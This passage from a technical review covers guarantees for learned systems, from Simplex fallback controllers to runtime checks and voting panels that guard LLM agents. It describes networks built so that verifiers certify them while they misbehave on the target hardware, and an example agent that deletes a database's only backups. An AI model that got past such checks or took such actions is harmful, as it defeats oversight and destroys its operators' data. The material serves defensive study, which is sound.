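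Marconato and colleagues tested three ways of combining networks with logical rules on the three-bit task, with all eight inputs in the training data. They trained 30 models with each method until they fitted the answers almost perfectly, and all 90 learned a shortcut. When they made the models read each bit separately, none learned a shortcut. For instance, if the same small network reads all three bits, inverting them changes the XOR, so training rules the inversion out. With only two bits, inverting both leaves the XOR unchanged, so the inversion would survive, as it does with the switches.

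The other tasks used handwritten digits and road scenes. The table gives results for DeepProbLog, a method that guarantees its answers follow from the reported concepts. F1 measures accuracy on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Task | What training used | F1 for answers | F1 for concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 16 of the 100 possible pairs | sums | 85.1 | 0.1 |
| Same | sums, digit labels, penalty for using only a few digits | 91.9 | 88.0 |
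| Digits, a few pairs | sums | 68.1 | 0.0 |
| Same | products | 100.0 | 37.6 |
| Same | sums and products | 100.0 | 99.8 |
| Driving | correct actions | 71.4 | 39.4 |
| Same | correct actions, concept labels | 68.2 | 60.5 |

In the first task, another method scored 99.3 on the sums and 0.2 on the digits. It had learned to get the sums right while misidentifying nearly every digit.

The driving task shows why this matters for safety. One of its rules is that a car must stop for a pedestrian or a red light. If the network reports every pedestrian as a red light, the car still stops every time. But if a developer reuses that network in an ambulance that may pass red lights in an emergency, the ambulance will drive at pedestrians. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* that such a shortcut also undermines verification. Someone could prove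 that a car always stops when its "pedestrian" signal is on, but the proof would not guarantee that the car stops for pedestrians if the signal means something else.

The same risk applies to a language model that learns to use a frozen calculator from final answers alone, as Saldyt and Kambhampati's did. If all the training problems are additions, the model can learn to send the two numbers in reverse order, because the sum is the same. It would then get subtractions wrong, although the calculator subtracts correctly.

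Labelling a few of the signals that pass between the two parts can help a great deal. *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) describes a method that compares each input with labelled examples called prototypes. On the task with 16 pairs of digits, one labelled example per digit raised DeepProbLog's F1 for the digits from 4% to 96%. A developer who can label these signals should probably do so, even if the final answers are already good.

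### A solver that never received readable input

A shortcut at least produces the right training answers, but sometimes the learned part fails to find any useful encoding. SATNet is a network layer that learns logical rules from examples, so it isn't a verified component, but it depends on its input as a verified component does. The original SATNet paper reported that the layer, together with a network for reading digits, solved 63.2% of photographed Sudokus in a test set, apparently without labels for the individual digits.

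Chang and colleagues found that the labels had leaked into training. The loss compared the output with the solution in all 81 cells, including the ones already filled in. SATNet passes those cells through unchanged, so for them the loss scored the digit reader's output directly, which trained it to recognize each digit. When Chang and colleagues removed these cells from the loss, accuracy fell to 0% in all ten training runs. On puzzles entered as numbers instead of photographs, accuracy stayed at 97.6%.

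Even with the leaked labels, eight of the ten runs failed completely. In the two that succeeded, SATNet began to solve puzzles only after the reader had learned to recognise digits. Chang and colleagues suggest training the reader separately if labels are available. If they aren't, the reader can first learn from the images alone. Topan, Rolnick and Si (2021), in *Techniques for Symbol Grounding with SATNet*, report that this kind of preparation let SATNet reach full accuracy without leaked labels.

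This failure is less dangerous than a shortcut because anyone who measures accuracy will notice it. But it shows that even if a gradient can pass through an exact or logical part, the part before it may not learn what to send.

### A verified controller with the wrong distance

A fallback controller also depends on its inputs, which usually come from sensors. The car in the earlier example can brake at 6 m/s². At 20 m/s, its decision module lets the learned driver continue only if the wall is at least 36.4 m away. If the wall is 35 m away but the sensor reports 37 m, the learned driver accelerates for another 0.1 seconds, and then the fallback takes over with 33 m left and a stopping distance of 34.3 m. The car hits the wall at about 4 m/s. With a correct reading, the fallback would have taken over immediately and stopped the car 1.7 m short of the wall.

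If the sensor never overstates the distance by more than 2 m, the engineers can require a reading of 38.4 m and the proof holds again. No margin helps if the sensor fails to detect the wall.

Assume-guarantee contracts make this dependence explicit. The controller's contract might assume that the reported distance is at most 2 m too long and that the brakes work, and guarantee that the car stops in time. The detector's contract might assume clear weather and an obstacle of a certain height, and guarantee an error of at most 2 m. To connect the two, an engineer has to show that the detector's guarantee implies the controller's assumption:

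G(detector) ⇒ A(controller)

The car then stops in time whenever the weather is clear, the obstacle is tall enough and the brakes work. If the detector guaranteed only 3 m, each part could satisfy its own contract and the car could still crash. Both contracts must also define "distance" the same way, because a sensor on the roof may be 2 m behind the front bumper.

The controller's proof applies only when its assumption about the detector's output holds, and there is no proof that a learned detector meets that assumption. A test score of 99.9% estimates how often the assumption holds, and the proof does not cover the remaining 0.1% of cases.

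### Perception Simplex

In *Perception Simplex*, Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022) apply the Simplex idea to this problem, backing up the learned detector with one that engineers can analyse. They looked at four fatal crashes of vehicles under automated control, all with public investigation reports. In three, the system did not detect an object in the vehicle's path (a truck, a white semi-trailer and a roadside crash cushion). In the fourth, the system kept reclassifying a pedestrian and ended up ignoring them.

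The backup has an easier job than the main detector. To avoid a collision, a car has to know where the obstacles are, but it doesn't have to know whether one is a pedestrian or a lamp post. Bansal and colleagues therefore use an existing geometric method that groups the points measured by a laser scanner into objects. They analysed when it is certain to detect an obstacle, and found a rule of the form

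y ≥ ax + b

where y is the obstacle's height, x is its distance, and a and b depend on the scanner and the method's settings.

This rule leads to a speed limit. If a is 0.01 and b is 0.1 m, the method is certain to detect an obstacle 0.5 m tall from 40 m away. A car that brakes at 6 m/s² after a delay of 0.1 seconds can stop within 40 m from any speed up to 21.3 m/s, or 77 km/h. For an obstacle 0.3 m tall, the certain range shrinks to 20 m and the speed limit to 54 km/h.

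While the car drives, the safety layer compares the two detectors' outputs. If the learned detector has missed an obstacle that the car might hit, the safety layer stops the car. The guarantee assumes that the scanner works, that data arrive on time, and that obstacles stand still or move away, so it doesn't cover a child running into the road. It also doesn't cover errors other than missed obstacles, such as a misread traffic light.

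### Letting the safety layer use learned information

Perception Simplex is cautious because its safety layer can't tell which lane an obstacle is in, so it may brake for a car parked safely to one side. The learned part provides lane positions, but safety standards forbid a safety layer from relying on unverified information. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) proposes conditions under which the safety layer may rely on such information, and adds links in both directions between the learned part and the safety layer.

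The link from the safety layer to the learned planner is easy to justify. When the planner proposes something unsafe, the safety layer sends it data on the missed obstacle and requests a new plan. The car carries out the new plan only if it passes the same check, and otherwise the fallback acts. In the nuPlan simulator, this let the car finish its route in 29 of 39 runs in which the planner had missed an obstacle in the car's lane.

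The link from the learned part to the safety layer needs more care. Bansal and colleagues draw the system as a diagram in which arrows show how faults can spread. The safety layer may use a learned function only if no path of arrows connects that function with the learned obstacle detector in either direction. Lane detection meets this condition, but an image-processing step that feeds the obstacle detector doesn't, because one fault there could both make the detector miss an obstacle and mislead the safety layer.

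When the safety layer has lane information, it brakes for obstacles in the car's own lane, releases the accelerator for those in neighbouring lanes, and ignores the rest. Bansal and colleagues tested this in another simulator, CARLA, running each system ten times in each situation. To imitate a missed obstacle, they replayed driving commands recorded on an empty road.

| System | Obstacle in lane: collisions | Obstacle in next lane: collisions | Obstacle in next lane: routes finished |
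|---|---|---|---|
| Learned driver alone | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Perception Simplex | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Synergistic Simplex, with lane information | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

Lane information clearly reduced unnecessary stops. With either safety system, the car never finished a route that had an obstacle in its own lane, because each run ended once the car had stopped. But the tests assumed that lane detection was always correct, so they couldn't show what happens when the lane information is wrong.

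Bansal and colleagues argue that the link doesn't weaken the guarantee, because a car that misjudges its lane is in danger anyway and Perception Simplex doesn't protect against that either. This is true of safety as a whole, but Synergistic Simplex, unlike Perception Simplex, needs lane positions to avoid hitting a stationary obstacle. If lane detection places a stopped lorry in the next lane when it is straight ahead, Perception Simplex brakes, while Synergistic Simplex may only release the accelerator. For this hazard, the new design has the same guarantee with one more assumption.

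Their own formulas show how much the extra assumption can matter. Suppose lane detection and obstacle detection both fail. Let f₁ be the probability that the lane fault alone leads to a dangerous command, f₂ the probability that the missed obstacle does so if nothing corrects it, and f₃ the probability that the lane fault misleads the safety layer. The probability of a dangerous command is then

- f₁ + f₂ − f₁f₂ for the learned driver alone
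- f₁ for Perception Simplex
- f₁ + f₂f₃ − f₁f₂f₃ for Synergistic Simplex

With f₁ = 0.2, f₂ = 0.9 and f₃ = 0.5, these come to 92%, 20% and 56%. Bansal and colleagues call the added risk marginal, but this is true only if f₃ is small or the two faults rarely occur together.

The faults might well occur together. In the CARLA tests, a single network called TransFuser++ detected both lanes and obstacles from the same camera and laser scanner. The two functions count as independent under the rule because no path leads from one to the other, but low sun or a dirty lens could affect both. An engineer who wants to use the lane link would need to measure how often the two detectors fail at the same time, which the diagram doesn't show.

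## How do arithmetic, updates and changed conditions erode a guarantee?

A verified component can lose its guarantee even if nobody trains it further and its inputs represent what they should. The proof may assume exact arithmetic, good brakes or a check that always finishes on time, and any of these assumptions can fail while the component stays the same.

### Exact proofs and rounded numbers

Most proofs about neural networks treat weights and signals as exact real numbers, but computers use floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits and round off the rest. In the common 32-bit format, 16,777,216 + 1 gives 16,777,216. The result of a sum can therefore depend on the order of the additions. In Sah's example, a computer starts with 16,777,216, adds 1 a hundred times and then subtracts 16,777,216. It gets 0 instead of the exact answer, 100. If it subtracts before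 adding the ones, it gets 100.

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used such errors to refute a verifier's claims. The claims concerned robustness, which means that no change to an image within a stated limit alters the network's answer. Their method had three steps:

1. Darken an image until the verifier only just certifies it as robust.
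2. Use the verifier to find the permitted change that comes closest to altering the answer.
3. Add random changes of at most 0.0000002 to the pixel values until the running network gives a different answer.

They tried this on 32 handwritten digits and 32 photographs, with five software routines that run the same network, and it worked in 82 of the 320 cases. One routine, which is faster but makes larger rounding errors, accounted for 32 of the 82. Zombori and colleagues (2021) fooled a verifier differently, by exploiting numerical errors in its own solver.

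Jia and Rinard chose images at the edge of what the verifier would certify. CROWN, a more conservative verifier, certified 29 of the 32 original digits but none of the darkened ones. But when Jia and Rinard designed the network's weights themselves, they got false certifications from CROWN too.

*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) proves that more careful rounding in the verifier doesn't solve the problem. A careful verifier calculates a lower and an upper bound for every number, rounding the lower one down and the upper one up. These bounds always contain the exact answer, but they may not contain the answer a particular machine computes. In Sah's example, a verifier that subtracts early calculates exactly 100, while a machine that subtracts last outputs 0.

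An attacker could put a sum like this into a network as a switch, so that the network behaves well in the verifier's calculations and badly on the target machine. Szász and colleagues built networks that detect the order or precision of a machine's calculations, and these misled every verifier the team tested. This mainly endangers people who use networks from untrusted sources, because the attacker has to choose the weights.

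The order of calculations also varies in ordinary use. Sah tested the unmodified Granite model on 60 word problems. It solved 41 when given one problem at a time and 42 when given eight at a time, because the computer added numbers in a different order.

One tempting remedy is to verify a slightly larger range of changes than necessary, but Jia and Rinard warn that this gives no guarantee. A sounder one is to restrict the numbers. If every signal is a multiple of s₀ and every weight a multiple of s₁, every exact sum of their products is a multiple of s₀s₁. Suppose the machine's error is always less than E. If

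s₀s₁ > 2E

then rounding the result to the nearest multiple of s₀s₁ recovers the exact sum, whatever the order of the additions. Chawla and Dhiman's compiled story generator also relies on whole numbers to get exact results. Research on networks with ordinary weights continues, for example in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026).

### An arithmetic circuit in different number formats

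Sah's multiplication circuit carries correctly as long as its error stays below 0.5, because its thresholds lie halfway between whole numbers. The table gives Sah's upper bounds on the error for sums up to 81.

| Number format | Error is at most | Exact carries proved? |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 0.146 | yes |
| Weights in bfloat16, calculations in 32-bit | 0.239 | yes |
| TF32, a faster format on NVIDIA chips | 0.303 | yes |
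| bfloat16, with sums in 32-bit | 1.43 | no |
| bfloat16, including sums | 6.64 to 14.70 | no |

In TF32 the proof holds for sums up to 133. In bfloat16, even with 32-bit sums, it holds only up to 28.

Actual errors are usually smaller than these bounds. Sah observed errors of 0.12 to 0.50 in bfloat16, which made about 1% of Granite's products wrong. Between 64 and 128, bfloat16 can represent only multiples of 0.5, so a small error can move a sum from 80 to the threshold at 79.5. In one case, a carry that was one too small changed the result of −348 × 29 from −10,092 to −9,082. Sah traced five wrong products to such errors, and all five came out right in 32-bit arithmetic. The Qwen circuit made no such mistakes in 400 products, because it reads each digit as a few exact zeros and ones.

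The chip can also affect accuracy. In another test, the Granite circuit wrote the right digits for all 600 problems on an Apple computer and for 598 on an NVIDIA A100. With 32-bit arithmetic, the circuit also got all 600 right on the A100.

A number format that is precise enough for one program may be too imprecise for another. Sah simulated a division circuit on 10,000 random pairs of numbers. The circuit was correct for every pair in 32-bit arithmetic, but for only 73.9% in TF32 and 56.1% in bfloat16. A developer who switches on TF32 to save time would keep the guarantee for multiplication but get about a quarter of the divisions wrong.

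Numbers too large for the format can also cause errors. FP16, another 16-bit format, is more precise than bfloat16 but can't store anything above 65,504. The circuit keeps itself silent with a constant of about two million, which FP16 turns into infinity. Multiplying infinity by zero gives "not a number", an error value that spreads through later calculations. Sah avoids this by limiting the circuit's constants to 4,096 in FP16.

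The silent state also depends on the standard rules for infinity. Fast-math settings let software use approximations or assume that infinities never occur, so the circuit might add small unwanted amounts to the scores for ordinary text. Sah lists these settings as unsupported. Other ways of speeding up the model are harmless. With PyTorch's compiler, for instance, the gates output exactly zero once their inputs fall to about −89, and the circuit pushes those inputs to about −307.

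Compression causes the largest errors. The circuit can tolerate an error of only 0.5, but in Sah's tests, storing its weights in 8 bits gave an error of 37.4, and storing them in 4 bits gave 81.0. This happens because the circuit divides numbers using a series of weights, each about 1.73 times the one before. A common 8-bit scheme gives the largest weight the value 127 and rounds the others to whole numbers. A weight eleven steps below the largest would be about 0.3, which rounds to zero.

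Compressing only the host works much better. With Granite's own weights in 4 bits and the circuit in 32-bit arithmetic, the five troublesome products were correct, and memory use fell from 6.83 GiB for the original model to 4.60 GiB. But the host's score on a set of science questions fell from 75.5% to 65.0%. A developer who compresses a model therefore needs to exclude the compiled module, which an automatic compression program may not do by default.

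### Wet brakes

The braking car's guarantee assumes that its brakes deliver 6 m/s². In the example, the fallback takes over at the last safe moment, with the car moving at 20.3 m/s and the wall 34.385 m away. Suppose the road is wet and the brakes deliver only 4 m/s². The car's speed v at the wall is then given by

v² = 20.3² − 2 × 4 × 34.385 ≈ 137

so the car hits the wall at about 11.7 m/s, or 42 km/h. It would have needed 51.5 m to stop.

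A much smaller loss of braking would still cause a serious crash. If a car starts braking at exactly the distance it needs with full braking B, but gets only b, it reaches the wall at

√(1 − b/B)

times its original speed. With b two thirds of B, this is 58%. With brakes only 10% weaker than assumed, it is still 32%, and with brakes 1% weaker it is 10%. The recoverable set therefore needs a margin for the worst brakes the car might plausibly have, including worn tyres and a heavy load. The price is that the fallback takes over earlier on dry roads too.

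The car could instead use different limits for wet and dry roads, but it would have to detect the wet road in time. Measuring the car's deceleration reveals the problem only once the fallback is already braking hard. A rain sensor or slipping wheels might give an earlier warning. Even with that warning, a car travelling at 20 m/s needs 50 m to stop at 4 m/s². If it detects the wet road 45 m from the wall and brakes at once, it still hits the wall at 6.3 m/s.

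The delivery robot built by Jäger and colleagues has a similar problem with bends. Its decision module estimates which curvatures the robot could meet during the longest possible recovery, and accepts a state only if the fallback can recover from it at every one of them. For the car, this would mean using the wet-road limit whenever any part of the road it might need for stopping could be wet.

This protects the robot only if the estimate includes the true curvature. The robot estimates curvature by fitting a circle to nearby points on the path. With 5 points on each side, the estimate follows sharp bends closely, but noise causes unnecessary takeovers. With 30, the estimate is steadier but can be too low at a sharp bend. Jäger and colleagues used 5 points in their ideal simulation and 30 on the real robot, so the estimate was more likely to miss a sudden bend on the real robot, where an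 accident was possible.

### Late checks and changed hardware

The car's decision module must also run every 0.1 seconds. Suppose the car is travelling at 20 m/s and is 36.4 m from the wall, the shortest distance at which the learned driver may continue, and the next check doesn't run. The learned driver then accelerates for 0.2 seconds instead of 0.1, which leaves the car 32.34 m from the wall at 20.6 m/s. It now needs 35.36 m to stop, so it hits the wall at about 6 m/s, even though the brakes work perfectly and the decision module's code has no errors.

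The decision module would have to require 39.4 m instead of 36.4 m to tolerate one missed check. Alternatively, each of the learned driver's commands could expire after 0.1 seconds unless the decision module renewed it, and a separate hardware timer could start the brakes when a command expired. The timer would protect against a delay of any length but would brake needlessly whenever a check was slightly late.

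Engineers often estimate the longest delay by measuring it. Jäger and colleagues timed 81,749 decisions on their robot, and the slowest took 4.13 milliseconds, well within the 50-millisecond deadline. If we count only whether each decision was late and treat the decisions as independent, we can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1 in 27,000 would be late. At 20 decisions per second, a rate near that limit would mean a late decision about every 23 minutes. The slowest decision was so far from the deadline that such a high rate is unlikely, but only a formal analysis of the software and processor could rule it out. Jäger and colleagues leave that analysis to future work.

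Such measurements apply only to the computer and software that the engineers tested. A new processor, an operating-system update or another program sharing the processor could lengthen the longest delay, even if the average improves. Nesti and colleagues' pendulum would have little room for added delay, because its slowest measured response left only 0.024 milliseconds to spare.

### What an update requires engineers to prove again

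Changing the fallback in a Simplex system requires a new recoverable set, whereas changing the learned controller does not. Jäger and colleagues considered 24 settings for their fallback and timed the analysis of one at about 100 minutes. If the others took as long, a full search would take about 40 hours, and it would have to be repeated if the robot's equations changed.

Replacing a compiled module can be much quicker. Sah's automatic compiler built a new arithmetic circuit in 2.7 seconds for Granite and 6.4 seconds for Qwen. However, the compiler has not itself been proven correct, so someone would have to test or verify each new circuit.

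Incremental verification tries to avoid repeating a whole proof by reusing the parts that an update leaves valid. Contracts make this easier. Suppose a component with assumptions A_old and guarantee G_old gets a replacement with assumptions A_new and guarantee G_new. The proof about the rest of the system still holds if

A_old ⇒ A_new and G_new ⇒ G_old

This means the replacement works in every situation where the old component did and guarantees at least as much. For example, an obstacle detector with a guaranteed error of at most 1.5 m can replace one with a guaranteed error of at most 2 m. But if the new detector works only in clear weather and the old one also worked in rain, it can't replace the old one, even though it is more accurate.

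A proof with room to spare can also cover small changes to a network's weights. Suppose a decision is safe when the score

s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₀₀x₁₀₀

is positive, where every x lies between −1 and 1, and an earlier proof shows that s is at least 0.5 for all permitted inputs. If an update changes each weight by at most δ, it changes s by at most 100δ. Any update with δ below 0.005 therefore keeps s positive, and a program could certify it just by comparing the old and new weights. A larger update might also be safe, but it would need a new proof.

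The program has to compare each version with the one in the original proof. If it compared each version only with the previous one, ten updates of 0.001 could add up to a change of 0.01, twice the limit, without any of them failing the check.

This method gets weaker in deep networks, because later layers can amplify a small change. If each layer can at most triple it, a change in the first of ten layers could grow almost 20,000-fold by the output. The simple bound would therefore reject nearly every update, even though the real effect is usually far smaller. More precise methods examine how the old proof works. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* cites one called proof transfer, which reuses a network's proof to certify approximate versions of that network.

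If nothing in the old proof can be reused, verifying the network again can take too much computation to be practical. Szász and colleagues note that settling every case exactly is an NP-complete problem, so no known algorithm is fast on every network. Faster verifiers sometimes fail to certify a safe network.

### Checking a certificate while the system runs

Some engineers train a network to act as a safety filter's barrier function. A network used this way to prove safety is called a neural certificate. Its conditions must hold in every relevant state, and retraining either the certificate or the controller can break them.

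Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025), in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, check the certificate only where the system is about to go. At regular intervals, their monitor does the following:

1. It measures the current state.
2. It calculates a region that contains every state the system could reach in the near future.
3. It verifies the certificate's conditions throughout that region.
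4. If the verification fails, it issues a warning, which can start a fallback.

This can save a lot of work. If a simple verifier has to check 100 points along each state variable, a system with six variables requires 100⁶, or a trillion, points, while a single path through those states requires only about 100. The monitor can't predict the exact path, so it has to check a wider region, but that region is still far smaller than the whole state space.

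The monitor must look far enough ahead to allow for its own delays. Let ε be the time between measurements and h the time the fallback needs to bring the system to safety. A check that starts at time t may take until t + ε to finish. The next check may not finish until t + 2ε, so until then the system relies on the earlier result. That result must therefore cover the period up to

t + 2ε + h

For a car that needs 3.4 seconds to stop and takes measurements every 0.1 seconds, the monitor has to look 3.6 seconds ahead. Henzinger and colleagues prove that a warning always comes in time if every check takes less than ε. This timing assumption may fail if a complicated certificate is checked on a slow computer.

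In a case study of a satellite rendezvous, Henzinger and colleagues report that the monitor found violations with minimal overhead. It needs no access to the controller, so engineers can use it with one they can't inspect. But it finds a faulty part of the certificate only when the system approaches that part, whereas a full proof would find the fault before deployment. It may also give false warnings, because the predicted region may include states the system would never reach.

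The predicted region must also be right. If the monitor uses a braking deceleration of 6 m/s² but the wet road allows less, it may approve a situation from which the car can't stop in time. The physical conditions therefore need checking as well as the certificate.

### Matching each assumption to a check

Some assumptions are easy to check before the system starts, while others need attention the whole time it is running.

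| Assumption | What can break it | How to detect this | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic is precise enough | new number format, chip or compression | compare the set-up with the one in the proof, and test the hardest inputs | run the component in 32-bit arithmetic or verify it again |
| The order of calculations doesn't matter | new software or batch size | repeat the same inputs in different set-ups | use whole numbers or prove a bound for every order |
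| Infinity and zero follow the standard rules | fast-math settings | check that a silent circuit outputs exactly zero | turn the settings off |
| The brakes deliver 6 m/s² | rain, worn tyres or a heavy load | rain sensor, wheel slip and regular brake tests | use a larger stopping distance before reaching the hazard |
| Checks finish on time | new computer or competing programs | separate hardware timer | let the fallback take over |
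| The component is the verified version | update | compare its hash with the recorded one | restore the old version or prove the property again |
| The neural certificate is valid | retraining, or a region nobody verified | check it ahead of the system | start the fallback, then repair the certificate |

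## Do fallback designs carry over to language models and software agents?

A software agent is a language model that acts by calling tools, such as programs that edit files, send messages or change a company's servers. Testing can't rule out mistakes, and some of them can't be undone. Simplex was designed for this kind of problem, so several groups have tried to put a simple, trustworthy check around an agent. The design carries over only partly, because some parts of a Simplex system have no obvious counterpart in software.

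### The parts of the analogy

| | Braking car | Agent that edits files | Agent that sends messages | Agent that changes a cloud system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State | distance and speed | all files and their saved versions | who has received what | servers, permissions, data and backups |
| Unsafe set | the car has hit the wall | a needed file is gone for good | an outsider has a secret | strangers can read the data, or it is lost |
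| Fallback | brake | restore a saved version | don't send | restore the old settings |
| Recoverable set | enough room to stop | a good saved version exists | the message hasn't left | the old settings exist and nobody has exploited the new ones |

Fallbacks are easier to design for software agents than for cars in two ways. A checker can often read the software's state exactly, whereas a car has to measure its distance to a wall with imperfect sensors. Files also usually stay as they are when an agent stops, so doing nothing is often a safe fallback. But an agent that stops halfway through moving data between two databases may leave both unusable.

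Fallback designs are hard to carry over to language models and software agents because it is hard to predict what their actions will lead to. Physics can predict a car's next state, but no equation can predict how a colleague will react to an email. An agent can also go from a harmless state to an irreversible one in a single step. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026) gives the example of an agent that tries to fix a connection timeout by opening a database to the whole internet. Restoring the old firewall settings is quick, but it doesn't retrieve any data that strangers copied in the meantime.

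Software designers can sometimes enlarge the recoverable set, which is much harder to do with a car. If an outbox holds an agent's messages for ten minutes before sending them, they are recoverable during that time. Saved versions make changes to files recoverable too. But this only helps if a person or program detects the mistake in time, and many mistakes are hard to define. For example, a program can't check whether an email is misleading the way it can check whether a file still exists.

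### A database agent and its backups

In another of He and Yu's examples, an agent must keep a database's disks less than 80% full. It finds a backup disk that is 95% full and has a folder called "active". The agent takes the name to mean that the backups inside are still being made, but they are the only copies that could be used to restore the database. The agent deletes them, which it has permission to do, using a correctly written command.

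Suppose a verified checker holds every deletion until it has confirmed that another copy of the data exists. It would allow the deletion in the example, because the live database still holds the data. If the live disk then failed, the data would be lost even though the checker had met its specification.

A better rule counts disks. Let n(x) be the number of separate disks that hold a good copy of record x. The checker permits a deletion only if afterwards

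n(x) ≥ 2 for every protected record x

If every record starts with at least two copies, a short induction like the one for the recoverable set shows that deletions never leave a record with fewer. Any one disk can then fail without losing a record, and the fallback is to restore the data from the other. This guarantee depends on several assumptions:

- The agent has no way to delete anything without going through the checker.
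- The copies are good, which someone has to establish by restoring them.
- The disks really are separate, and not two sections of one device.
- Nothing changes between the check and the deletion. If a record has three copies and two deletion requests arrive together, each would leave two copies on its own, but together they leave one. The checker therefore has to handle requests one at a time.

Even if all of these hold, the agent can still do harm. It could set every price in the shop to zero or publish the customer list, neither of which is a deletion. It could also delete the wrong customers' live records, which the company could restore, but perhaps only after losing hours of business. If the rule protects everything on the disk, the agent may also fail at its task, because the disk stays 95% full. The company would need to decide which records no longer need protection, such as backups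 more than 30 days old.

*Sovereign Agentic Loops* (2026) proposes the same kind of check for agents in general. In this design, a deterministic program examines the real state of the system before any action goes ahead, so the guarantee doesn't depend on the model being correct or well-intentioned.

He and Yu try to address questions that no such program can answer. In their design, a panel of language models votes on each change, and a gate lets the change through only with enough valid, signed votes. They argue on paper that no change can pass the gate without those votes, provided that the gate controls every change and its keys stay secret. This argument doesn't show that an approved change is safe, which they could only estimate. They ran each of 120 unsafe synthetic scenarios five times. A model reviewing its own proposal approved 18.5% of the unsafe changes, a set of fixed rules approved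 34.7%, and the panel approved 0.3%. The panel also rejected 3.1% of safe changes.

The panel works only if its members make different mistakes. A panel made up of copies of one small model approved 21.0% of the unsafe changes. The mixed panel approved 8.4% in a simulation where its members always failed together.

### Guaranteeing the form of an output

A checker can only examine a request it can read. Constrained decoding ensures this by giving zero probability to any next token that would break a required format, such as JSON, a common data format. Suppose a field accepts only "true" or "false", and the model gives "maybe" 70%, "true" 20% and "false" 10%. Constrained decoding removes "maybe" and rescales "true" to 67% and "false" to 33%.

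Every finished output then has the right form, but its content may still be wrong. The database agent's request will always contain a true or false answer to "is there a backup?", but that answer is the model's guess.

Removing tokens one at a time can also distort the model's choices. Suppose an answer can begin with A or B. The model gives A 90%, but only 1% of what it would write after A fits the format, while everything it would write after B does. Among the model's valid answers, the share that begin with A is

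(0.9 × 0.01) / (0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 1) ≈ 8%

Constrained decoding nevertheless begins with A 90% of the time, because both letters are allowed as a first token.

In practice, this distortion seems to reduce accuracy less than asking for a format does. *The Format Tax* (2026) compared six models on three tasks and four formats. Average accuracy was 61.5% when the models answered freely, 57.3% when the prompt asked for a format, and 55.7% when constrained decoding also enforced it. Enforcement raised the share of correctly formatted answers from 55.7% to 92.2%. Of the 39 combinations of model, task and format with a statistically significant effect, 36 already showed it with the prompt alone.

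*Constrained Decoding* (2026) is more favourable, finding that constrained decoding consistently beat unconstrained decoding when the prompt asked for the same format that the decoder enforced, though reasoning inside JSON could still do worse than reasoning freely. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) suggests this is because a small model may need to write out its working, and a rigid format can force that working into fields designed for other software. The result may be a wrong answer in a valid format, which is harder to notice than a malformed one. These findings are compatible and suggest letting a model reason freely and constraining only the final tool call.

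### Checking actions against rules

A request in the right form may still break a rule. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a small language for writing such rules, each with a trigger, a condition and a response. One rule requires the user's approval for any bank transfer to someone outside their family.

Wang and colleagues report that AgentSpec stopped more than 90% of unsafe programs written by a coding agent. By their counts, the rules flagged 333 of the 422 programs that the agent tried to run, or 79%. The share rises to 91% if we leave out two categories in which the programs turned out not to contain the intended fault. After inspecting the flagged programs, they judged 58 to be harmless. They had also written the rules from descriptions of the same risks that they tested, so the result is weak evidence of how well AgentSpec handles unfamiliar ones. With rules written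 by OpenAI's o1, an older model, AgentSpec caught 87% of the risky code, but only 71% of the hazards in tasks for household robots.

Chen, Kang and Li (2025), in *ShieldAgent*, had GPT-4o extract the rules from policy documents. Some of these rules may be wrong, so ShieldAgent gives each a weight and calculates how well the situation would fit the rules with and without the proposed action. It allows the action if

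P(with action) − P(without action) ≥ ε

where ε sets how strict it is. It found 90.1% of the broken rules, with false alarms in 4.8% of cases. The design uses temporal logic and runs checking code, but its verdict is a weighted judgement and not a proof.

*VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to write both a policy program and the conditions it must satisfy. Nagini, a verifier for Python programs, then proves that the program satisfies them. For the database agent, Nagini might prove that the program refuses a deletion whenever its input `backup_exists` is false. But when VeriGuard runs, another language model call sets that input based on the situation. If the model wrongly enters "true", the verified program allows the deletion.

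In tests with four models, VeriGuard cut the average success rate of attacks from about 50% or more to zero. An ordinary language model that judged each action also cut it to zero, so the proof wasn't necessary for that result. But agents finished more of their tasks with VeriGuard. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, they finished 63.3%, compared with 40.2% when the language model judged their actions. Miculicich and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee depends on a person checking that the conditions express what the user wanted.

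Agent-C relies less on a model's reading of the situation. Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, describe how it works:

1. A developer writes rules about the order of actions, such as "identify the customer before opening an order".
2. As the model writes a tool call, Agent-C looks up any facts it needs in the records of earlier calls and in the database.
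3. A solver, a program that decides whether logical formulas can be true, checks whether the call would break a rule.
4. If it would, the model has to write a different call.

On simulated customer-service tasks, the share of runs that obeyed the rules rose from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5. Both models also completed more tasks, with increases of 3.4 and 4.5 percentage points.

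One of Agent-C's rules shows how a translation into logic can go wrong. The shop's policy allows refunds to the original payment method or to an existing gift card in the customer's account. The published rule requires that the payment method match the original or that its name contain "gift_card". Taken alone, this rule would accept somebody else's gift card. Another rule or the refund tool might block such a refund, but the solver can't detect that the rule differs from the policy, because it checks only what the developer wrote.

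A rule can also fail because the records lack the information needed to check it. For example, a checker can enforce a ban on sending confidential data to outsiders only if the records show where each piece of data came from. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) tried formal monitoring on existing records of attacks and found that the monitoring's value depended as much on what those records contained as on what the rules could express.

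### What a blocked agent does next

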